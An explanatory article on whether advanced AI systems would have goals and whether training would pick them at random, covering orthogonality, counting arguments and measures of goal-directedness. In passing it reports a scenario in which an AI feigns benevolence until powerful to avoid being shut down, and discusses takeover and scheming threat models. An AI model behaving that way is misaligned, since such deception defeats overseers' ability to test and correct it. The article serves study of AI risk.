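# Would an AI system have goals, and would training pick them at random?

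## The argument from the space of possible goals

The argument from the space of possible goals is meant to show that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would probably be disastrous for humanity. Its premises are that advanced AI systems will have goals, and that nearly all possible goals would leave no room for human beings if a capable enough system pursued them. The conclusion is that the system people eventually build will probably wipe them out. The argument took shape between about 2008 and 2012, much of it around the Singularity Institute, a research group in San Francisco that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One common objection is that even if most possible goals are dangerous, it doesn't follow that the system people build will probably have one of them. Whether it follows depends a good deal on how AI systems are developed.

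### How training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. It takes numbers that encode an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, combines them with the parameters through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs numbers that encode an answer. Before training, the parameters are random and the answers are useless. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay critical of the argument, Gyges points out that an untrained network produces either nothing or white noise.

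Training changes the parameters. Developers first choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's answer falls from the wanted one. For a language model the usual task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people have written, and the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A procedure called gradient descent then does the same thing over and over. It runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, works out for each parameter whether a tiny increase would raise or lower that loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one step is

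$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. After enough steps the network predicts well. Nobody has written down the rules by which it does so.

Developers use reinforcement learning for tasks that have no correct answer to copy, such as winning a game or writing a reply that people find helpful. The system acts, a program or a human rater scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system's parameters to make actions that led to a high score more likely. This score, called the reward, acts on the parameters from outside the system. The finished system may pursue reward, pursue something that happened to go along with reward, or have nothing that should be called a goal.

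Training data also never fully determine the result. Infinitely many curves pass through any five points on a graph, but a curve-fitting program returns only one. A training procedure's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias, and it depends on factors such as the design of the network and the size of the training steps. Several different goals could lead to the same good behaviour on every training example. Inductive bias would then determine which of them a system ends up with, if any.

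### Final goals, instrumental goals and goal space

A goal here is an outcome towards which a system organises its behaviour across changes in circumstances, so that if one route to it is blocked, the system takes another. Philosophers distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the usual definitions for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which values a final goal in its own right and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final one. For somebody saving to buy a house, the money is an instrumental goal. The space of possible goals in this argument contains only final goals, because instrumental goals follow from final goals and the circumstances.

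Goal space is the set of all goals a system could have, under some chosen way of describing them. Goals could be described as English sentences of up to a hundred words, each naming an outcome. The set is far larger if they are described as utility functions, which are rules that assign a number to every possible state of the world. The word "space" comes from mathematics and suggests a picture in which similar goals lie close together and human goals fill a small region.

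*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) opens by applying this picture to whole minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but they have nearly identical brains and are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. An artificial mind could lie far from both. Bostrom's examples are systems whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or maximise the number of paperclips.

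### The orthogonality thesis

From there Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, goes on to the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name refers to two axes at right angles on a graph, one for intelligence and one for final goals, with a possible agent at nearly every point. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, credits Bostrom with the first formal statement and finds the idea implicit in work that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute published in 2008.

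The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", since a search for the best plan can serve any end. The natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is worth wanting and then want it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires.

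There are exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* also distinguishes two readings of the claim. On the strong reading, almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment, while on the weak reading, each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples count only against the strong reading.

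On either reading, the thesis is about what is possible and gives no probability to any goal. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the logical possibility of these combinations does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He adds that a system devoted to the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one with humane values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which orthogonality does not support. In the same paper, he lists ways to predict what a superintelligent system would pursue. One is to know what its designers intended, if they are competent enough to carry it out. Another applies to a mind copied from a human brain, which may keep that human's motives. Both are reasons to expect some goals more than others.

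*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses evolution to illustrate the difference between what is possible and what is expected. A species that works towards its own extinction is possible, but natural selection is very unlikely to produce one. The paper also argues that training on next-token prediction can lead to goals that threaten humanity, so one can draw this distinction and still be worried.

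Others think the thesis misdescribes intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence is completely separate from values. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to aid survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a weak objection to a claim about logical possibility, since the history of animals does not limit what could exist. It is a stronger objection to any assumption that all pairings of intelligence and goal are equally likely. If the process that makes a system capable also shapes what it values, some pairings will occur often and others never.

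### Three premises

To get from possibility to a forecast, the argument needs three premises.

1. Advanced AI systems will have goals.
2. Most possible goals, pursued effectively, are incompatible with human survival.
3. The goal that a system gets is like a random draw from the space of possible goals.

The conclusion is that an advanced AI system will probably have a goal incompatible with human survival and will cause a catastrophe if it can pursue that goal effectively. The claim that most goals are deadly rests mainly on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and surviving, are useful for many different final goals.

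Take away any one premise and the conclusion no longer follows. If advanced systems had no goals, and simply turned inputs into outputs as a translation program does, then the contents of goal space would tell us nothing about them. If most goals were harmless, a random draw would probably yield a harmless one. The premise about the random draw is the easiest to overlook, and a small invented example shows how much work it does. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and 990 of them are deadly. A draw that gives each goal the same chance produces a deadly goal 99% of the time. Now suppose a training procedure ends at one of the ten harmless goals nine times out of ten. The deadly share of the space is still 99%, but the chance of a deadly goal has fallen to 10%. In general, if D is the set of deadly goals and p(g) is the probability that training produces goal g, then

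$$P(\text{deadly goal}) = \sum_{g \in D} p(g)$$

and the size of D fixes this sum only if p is the same for every goal. Philosophers have a rule for assigning equal probabilities when nothing is known to favour any possibility, the principle of indifference, but people who state the argument seldom say that they rely on it.

The argument could also work from a weaker premise than an even draw from all possible goals: developers try to instill a good goal but fail, and the goals that result vary widely. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the case for existential risk in this form before listing its gaps. In that outline, nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful system a specific goal, and theory suggests that machine learning will generally produce goals other than the intended ones. The resulting "randomly aberrant goals" are probably bad enough to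 cause extinction. This premise is easier to believe than an even draw, but it makes the argument depend on how much the resulting goals typically differ from the intended one. Grace guesses that the difference could be small for a system trained to have human-like goals, unless training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share them.

### How the argument developed

Gyges traces the argument to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds, with all of humanity as a dot. Yudkowsky considered every mind whose design fits into a trillion bits. There are two to the power of a trillion such designs, so a claim that all minds have some property has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has it has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky used this to warn readers against generalising about "AIs" as if they were one kind of thing. Gyges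 grants that the argument does not yet include a claim that anyone will draw a mind at random; the size of the space might show only that minds with a given property can exist.

Gyges finds the idea of a random draw in later writing from the same circle. One statement of the orthogonality thesis says that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we find worthwhile. Another text calls the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges takes these passages to show that MIRI's case has always been a counting argument, an inference from "there are more possible systems with property X" to "we will probably get a system with X". The evidence is more mixed. The remark about a random utility function is conditional, and the claim about what happens "no matter how it was trained" could rest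 on a belief that developers cannot steer training. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the institute's introduction to the subject, describes the difficult task of "selecting", from all the minds that people could design, an AI that wants to be friendly, which would be a deliberate choice rather than a random draw.

Critics at the time had trouble finding the argument in one place. In October 2010 Ben Goertzel, who was building an open-source general AI system called OpenCog, published an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) about what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the idea that progress towards advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund OpenCog, and Goertzel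 had held the title of Director of Research at the institute. He wrote that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the idea, so he assembled one with four parts from conversations and online material.

| Ingredient | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans | "Reasonably plausible", though he was not convinced; great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
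| Human value is complex and fragile, so a roughly human-like value system may not be good enough | Doubted it; human values have changed over time and take many forms, which suggests they are robust |
| A "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself beyond human control, is fairly likely | Possible, but very unlikely before a system clearly matches a highly intelligent human, and the path there would be gradual |
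| A hard takeoff from a system without a provably friendly design would very probably disregard humans | Had no strong sense of the probability; expected experiments with early systems to inform it |

The ingredient Goertzel came closest to accepting is a conditional claim about what would happen if one pulled a mind at random. One can fully believe it without thinking that anybody will do so. When Goertzel joins the ingredients together, however, the resulting AI has an architecture "drawn from the vast majority" of those that do not suit human values, and none of the ingredients includes the claim that builders will draw from that majority. His general complaint was that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. He proposed instead to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence,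 and then decide about more powerful ones.

The most explicit early version comes from a classroom. In the spring of 2011 Geoff Anders, of an organisation called Leverage Research, spent three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes trying to persuade them that an AGI would soon cause human extinction. Anders (2011), in *AGI threat persuasion study*, reports that he used both rational and non-rational methods, and that surveys before and after showed a statistically significant shift: students now expected AGI to have a larger and a worse impact. The result tells us about persuasion and nothing about AI. But the study contains an "AGI Apocalypse Argument" in numbered steps, and a commenter on *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a post about it on the web forum LessWrong, copied out the end of it. In paraphrase:

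- Step 12: for almost any goals an AGI would have, pursuing them with an overwhelmingly large effect on the world would be a catastrophe for humans.
- Step 13: therefore, if people invent an AGI with almost any goals, there will be a catastrophe for humans.
- Step 14: if people will invent an AGI soon, and step 13 is true, then there will be an AGI catastrophe soon.
- Step 15: therefore, there will be an AGI catastrophe soon.

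Step 13 drops the condition about an overwhelmingly large effect, so the argument needs another reason to think the AGI will be powerful enough. The larger gap is in step 14, where "almost any goals" allows exceptions, and the AGI that people actually invent might be one. Step 14 rules this out only if the invented AGI is typical of the whole set, so its conditional again assumes a random draw.

### Almost any program crashes

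The commenter who copied out the steps saw the gap and parodied the argument by saying that almost any possible computer program crashes, so the programs people write will crash. Someone replied with a more obvious parallel, that almost any string of characters is gibberish, so books will be gibberish. According to the discussion under *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, you can learn very little about real programs from one chosen at random, because intelligent people select the programs that get written and kept.

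Gyges makes the same reply with biology. Creationists argue that so few of the possible proteins work that nature could never have found one. But natural selection keeps what works and builds on it, and working proteins resemble other working proteins, so evolution never has to search most of the possibilities. Training likewise starts from human data, and developers build new systems on earlier ones.

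The parody defeats the argument as Anders wrote it. The share of possible programs that have a property is not the probability that an actual program has it, and the same goes for goals. But the parody does not show that AI systems will turn out well. The participant who brought up books said the argument also needs the premise that gibberish-free books are very hard to write and that a naive first attempt will almost certainly fail. This participant added that a matching premise exists for AGI but that Anders's version leaves it out. The repaired argument needs evidence about how hard the task is, and the size of the space does not provide it.

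Another participant in the discussion replied that programs do crash constantly, but users rarely notice because programmers test and repair the code many times before anyone else sees it. That debugging requires the programmer to survive the failures. This participant argued that the first serious run of an AI able to improve itself might be an attempt to take over the world, with no second try. The parody's author was unimpressed, replying that the first machine intelligences would be stupid and their early versions would crash. By the time cleverer ones arrived, there would be better test equipment and trustworthy machines to help. The author added that engineers had built trains, bridges and skyscrapers with few disasters on the scale of the *Titanic*. Someone else argued that if code is that buggy, it is absurdly unlikely that the first version whose intelligence works will also be friendly.

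The disagreement had shifted from the number of possible goals to whether developers can notice a bad one in time. Gyges thinks they can, as long as each new system is a modest step from the last and they have not badly misjudged the size of that step or how well they understand their existing systems. The comparison with software is least reassuring here, because a program that crashes reveals its fault at once and an unsafe AI might not. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that such an AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since its developers would otherwise destroy it before it could achieve its goal. Testers who looked only at its behaviour could conclude that it had been debugged.

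## What it means for an AI system to have a goal

Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal. It switches the heating on when a room is cold and off when the room is warm, so it reliably brings about a certain temperature. But *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) reports that some writers think a thermostat only behaves, in some ways, as if it were an agent. So the premise that advanced AI systems will have goals could be true in one sense of "goal" and false in another.

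There are three main accounts of what it means to have a goal. On the interpretive account, a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps predict what it does. On the behavioural account, goal-directedness is a number calculated from the system's choices and their effects. On the structural account, a system has a goal if it internally represents an objective and searches for ways to satisfy it.

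### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

A simpler definition would be that a system has a goal if it maximises a utility function. Decision theorists model a rational agent this way, as one that picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Coherence arguments support this model. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, their gist is that whatever you care about, you do best to give it consistent numerical values and maximise the expected sum. These arguments seem to imply that any sufficiently capable AI will maximise a utility function and therefore have goals.

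The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a system's behaviour is not goal-directed just because it maximises some utility function. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, his reasoning is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

One can prove the first line by writing the function down. Take any system, let h be everything that has happened to it so far, and let a be an action. Then define

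$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For any system, you can write a utility function that gives it the highest possible utility at every step, whatever it does. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches around. The function is useless for prediction, because you have to know what the creature will do before you can write the function. The reply to Shah accepts his argument as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Any useful account of goals has to exclude this trivial function.

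### The interpretive account

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several "stances" for explaining a system. In the physical stance, you predict what the system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett thought people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes him to claim, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only better and worse ways to model it.

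In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises a goal. The device description is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The two descriptions are about equally simple for a thermostat. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Its device description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

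To compare the descriptions, an observer draws up a list of possible agents and a list of possible devices. Let y be the actions that the system took. M_g(y) is the average probability that the agents on the list would act this way, and M_d(y) is the same average for the devices. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid y)=\frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y)+M_d(y)}$$

The trivial utility function doesn't help predict behaviour, because a list with a separate function for every conceivable behaviour spreads its probability over all of them and so predicts none of them well.

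Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared the odds that it was an agent, which would head for one of the balloons and make occasional mistakes, with the odds that it was a device, which would choose each move from its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. About 10¹⁴ different rules fit that description of a device. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were over 900 to one that it was an agent. The odds still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because that balloon was hard to reach at all.

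Whether something is judged an agent or a device depends partly on the observer. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer who assumed a single fixed goal would have strongly favoured calling it a device, while one who allowed for changes of goal would have strongly favoured calling it an agent. The judgment also depends on how much computing power programs need. If they needed none, an observer could always describe an agent as a device with a planning program inside, and the agent description could then be favoured only by a limited amount.

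*Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that the method has problems in simple settings where only a few behaviours are possible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether algorithms of this kind could separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

### The behavioural measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they ask how goal-directed a system is rather than whether it is an agent. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system is pursuing a certain goal, and the other assumes that it is choosing at random. The score is the amount by which the goal improves the prediction. For a single decision it is

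$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta U(d',s)}}$$

Here s is the situation the system observes, D is the action it takes, n is the number of actions available, and π gives the actual probabilities of its choices. U(d,s) is the expected utility of action d in situation s under the proposed goal. The number β sets how strongly the model favours better actions. When β is zero, the model picks at random, and when β is large, it picks the best action almost every time. β is set to the value that best predicts the system's behaviour, so a system that pursues a goal clumsily can still score above zero. "Maximum entropy" means that the model is as random as it can be for a given level of success, so it includes no assumptions about the system except the goal and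 how well the system pursues it.

Suppose a mouse faces four doors and can see which one has cheese behind it. Let U be 1 for the cheese and 0 for anything else, and take logarithms to base 2 so that the answer is in bits. If the mouse always chooses the cheese, the model's probability for its choice approaches 1 as β grows, and the score is

$$\log_2 1-\log_2\tfrac14=0+2=2\text{ bits}$$

If the mouse chooses at random, the model fits best with β = 0, which gives each door a probability of ¼ and a score of −2 + 2 = 0 bits. A mouse that takes the cheese door 70% of the time and each other door 10% of the time scores about 0.64 bits.

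A system can be completely predictable and still score 0 for a particular goal. Suppose a mouse always goes through the leftmost of four doors, and the cheese is equally often behind each. You could predict every move the mouse makes, but it scores 0 bits for cheese because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help you predict those moves. It would score 2 bits for the goal of being behind the leftmost door. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores about 0.42 bits for cheese, because a negative β predicts avoidance better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a negative sign.

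The score can be interpreted as the strength of the evidence for a goal over pure chance. A score of two bits means that the mouse's choice was four times as probable if it was after cheese as if it was choosing at random. Longer tasks can provide more evidence, so ten decisions with four options each could yield up to 20 bits. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

When the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. One experiment did this in a small grid world where wind blows an agent towards a cliff. When the target was enlarged from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, since a system is more likely to do well on an easy goal by accident. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked exactly like an agent that wanted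 only those.

A system's score depends on which outcomes researchers consider. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, which is the problem of the trivial utility function again. The authors therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. The measure avoids this problem by letting researchers score goals about the state of the world instead. But a system may be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure, so a low score doesn't show that it has no goal.

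The measure also can't always tell instrumental goals from final ones, which is a problem for an argument about the space of final goals. When a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one.

### The structural account

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the structural account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through options, such as possible outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. You can write down a utility function that the cap maximises just by behaving like a bottle cap, but the structural account excludes such trivial functions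 because nothing in the cap represents them.

A neural network can be the product of a search without running one itself. Gradient descent searches for parameters that make an image classifier accurate, but the finished classifier generally doesn't search for anything. Training could also produce a network that does run its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one the developers used to score the network.

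In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this a "very mechanistic" definition and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives. The advantage of the mechanistic definition is that whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on who is observing it. But applying it requires examining the system's internals, and it may not be obvious what counts as a search in a network with billions of parameters. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search is enough to expect a coherent objective, though they admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

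### Four systems compared

The accounts agree about some systems and come apart on others.

| System | Interpretive account | Behavioural measure | Structural account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | High for room temperature, but at most 1 bit per on/off choice | No goal |
| Lookup table copied from a chess engine | Goal of winning | Same score as the engine | No goal |
| Chess engine | Goal of winning | High for winning | Goal: a good position by its own scoring |
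| Language-model agent given a task | Usually a goal of finishing the task | Depends on the outcomes measured | Unsettled |

A thermostat stores a target temperature, which is arguably a represented objective. But it never compares possible actions, so on the structural account it isn't an optimiser.

A lookup table shows the difference most clearly. Such a table, too large to build in practice, would list the move a chess engine would make in every position. It would behave exactly as the engine does, so the two would get the same MEG score, which depends only on behaviour and its effects. Assuming "it wants to win" would also be by far the shortest way to predict either one. Yet the table, like the bottle cap, is a product of optimisation that contains no search and no objective. A small table of reactions, such as "turn right at a wall", would look like a device even on the interpretive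 account.

A chess engine fits all three accounts. It searches through sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to. But the objective it represents is the score, which is only its programmers' estimate of how good a position is. If the estimate is wrong, the engine can choose moves that score highly but lose the game.

*Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This provides a test that distinguishes the engine from the table without examining the inside of either. If someone changed how the knight moves and entered the new rule in the engine, the engine would find new plans, while the table would keep giving the old moves. A thermostat also fails the test, because if it were connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it would still switch the machine on when the room is cold.

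A language-model agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by running commands on a computer. If a user asks it to fix a bug in a program, you can predict much of what it does by assuming it is trying to fix the bug. A measure of this should use the state of the program rather than the agent's text. The measured outcome also has to include the instruction, because the agent would have pursued something else if the user had asked for it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a failure may show only that the task was too hard. They decoded a rough map and multi-step plans from the internal activity of one such agent, but having a plan is not the same as searching over scored alternatives.

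The goal of this kind of agent is also harder to locate. The user's instruction supplies the task, while training determines how the model responds to instructions. A model with the same parameters can therefore have a different task each time someone uses it.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Part of the disagreement is about whether a goal is something inside a system that causes its behavior or a summary of that behavior. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call the first view goal realism and the second goal reductionism. As reductionists, they think an AI learns rules of thumb that different situations activate, and that people may or may not find it convenient to describe the result as pursuit of a goal. They say Dennett is on their side, along with the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland and Alex Rosenberg.

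Belrose and Pope mainly target a picture that the researcher Joe Carlsmith describes in a report on scheming AIs, in which a mind has a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". If you replace the contents of the slot, the engine smoothly starts pursuing the new goal. The orthogonality thesis is easiest to imagine this way, and so is a random draw of goals, where training builds the engine and an arbitrary goal ends up in the slot. If goals only summarise behaviour, there may be no separate thing to draw. Belrose and Pope use this point in their wider case against counting goals.

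They think training is unlikely to produce a goal slot because it would be inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully flexible engine has to store information irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needs it, and can't take shortcuts that work for only one task. Networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than ones put together from separately trained, reusable parts. This is a good reason to doubt that the goal would be perfectly separate from the engine, but a weaker reason to doubt a partial separation, since a language-model agent can already work on very different tasks with one set of parameters. In that case, however, the user fills the slot, so the goal isn't an accident of training.

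Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective may have little to do with what a system does. Their example is a program that plans hospital operations. A language model writes, say, 100 possible plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This program has an explicit objective and a search, as the structural account requires. But it can only return one of 100 plans that the language model was already likely to write. Its behaviour depends on the language model as well as the classifier, so "minimise the chance of a lawsuit" may describe it badly.

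They expect that with a much larger N, the program would find plans that the classifier wrongly scores highly, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, but would not become a schemer. The classifier learned from real medical plans, so there is no reason to expect it to give its best score to a plan for blackmailing the hospital's managers.

The example shows that an inner objective need not lead to cunning pursuit of that objective in the outside world. But it supports reductionism only in part. To explain why the program stops operating on patients, one has to mention the classifier's scores, which are inside the program. The result is also bad for the patients. And because the program picks from plans that something else wrote, the example tells us less about a system that works out its plans by reasoning about how to get a high score. Belrose and Pope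 concede that real inner optimisers would be more complicated, but they expect the same basic dynamics.

Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, and in their usual surroundings small black dots are mostly flies. A frog that aims at black dots therefore catches just as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about whether the frog was aiming at flies or at black dots, and he used this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following Rosenberg, conclude instead that there is no precise inner goal for selection to get right. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet, and gradient descent likewise only has to produce suitable behaviour.

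A realist can reply that two systems may behave alike in training and differently afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. It could learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and either would score perfectly in training. If one network has learned each rule and both are put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, one goes to a blue door and the other goes to a red object. The maze and their training records are the same, so something inside the networks must differ.

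This is correct, but reductionists can accept it too. Belrose and Pope say in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible scenario. The blue-door maze is such a scenario, so reductionists can also say that the two networks had different goals all along. The networks differ inside, but the maze alone can't show whether they represent different objectives or just have different sets of habits, one triggered by doors and the other by the colour red.

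The reply is a stronger objection to the claim that good behaviour is easy to train. Good behaviour in likely situations is enough only if training covers the situations that will matter later. Belrose and Pope themselves list it as a major open question which learned patterns will become more influential in unfamiliar circumstances. A reductionist therefore still needs a way to predict what a system will do in the blue-door maze.

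### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its internals. They take the mouse example from MacDermott and colleagues' paper and remove the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so a mouse that is looking for cheese may wander about just like one that isn't. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards things it can't influence. But MEG gives all these mice a score of zero, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The example better supports a point MacDermott and colleagues already concede, that a system can have a goal without showing it.

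Their point about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later? We can always add another condition to a description of a goal, and the observed behaviour may fit the description with or without it. The grid-world experiment had the same problem when the agent seemed to want only the nearest target squares.

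Adding a second mouse makes the calculation harder in practice. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the calculation needs game theory, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

It is also hard to identify a system's goal by looking inside it. Two systems could pursue cheese through completely different internal processes, so a method that recognises the goal in one might miss it in the other. A goal may also depend partly on the system's surroundings. A mouse might be aware only of looking for something yellow and still be searching for cheese. To support this argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to work out from a network's parameters which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance.

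This experiment is weak evidence about goals. Sorting points into two groups isn't much like pursuing an outcome, and the paper acknowledges that the failure could be due to the kind of classifier used. Raw parameters may also be a poor place to look for goals. Arghal and colleagues recovered information about plans from a network's activity while it worked on a task.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. They think such measures can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. The verdicts aren't all arbitrary, either. The choice of hypotheses affected the result for the triangle that changed direction, but an observer with the same lists of hypotheses would need very lopsided initial beliefs to call the triangle that ran in circles an agent.

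As an alternative, Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watching what they do, without trying to decide what they want. This avoids arguments about inner goals, but the simulations have to resemble the conditions the agents will meet later. For example, a simulation in which every door is red would not reveal the difference between the two maze-solving networks. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the conditions agents meet will keep changing.

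## Why an advanced AI system might come to have goals

The premise that advanced AI systems will have goals can mean at least three things. A system might have some goals, meaning it works around obstacles to finish whatever task a user gives it. It might have long-term goals about the world months or years after the task is over. Or it might have one fixed goal that overrides everything else, like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A coding agent that fixes a bug and then stops has a goal only in the weakest of these senses. That isn't enough for the argument from goal space, because a system that has no goals beyond fixing the bug has little reason to gather power for the future.

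People who expect advanced AI systems to have goals mostly argue that inconsistent preferences put a system at a disadvantage, that users will pay for systems that pursue goals, or that intelligent animals have goals.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay a fee of 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash, and a trader makes it a series of offers.

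| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Agent then has | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | 100 |
| C for A | It prefers C to A | C | 99 |
| B for C | It prefers B to C | B | 98 |
| A for B | It prefers A to B | A | 97 |

The agent is back where it began, but 3 poorer. After k rounds it has 100 − 3k, so after 33 rounds it has A and a cash balance of 1. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits such an agent, because the numbers would have to satisfy

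$$u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$$

and no number is greater than itself. If the agent reversed its preference between A and C, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 would fit, and it would refuse to trade A away.

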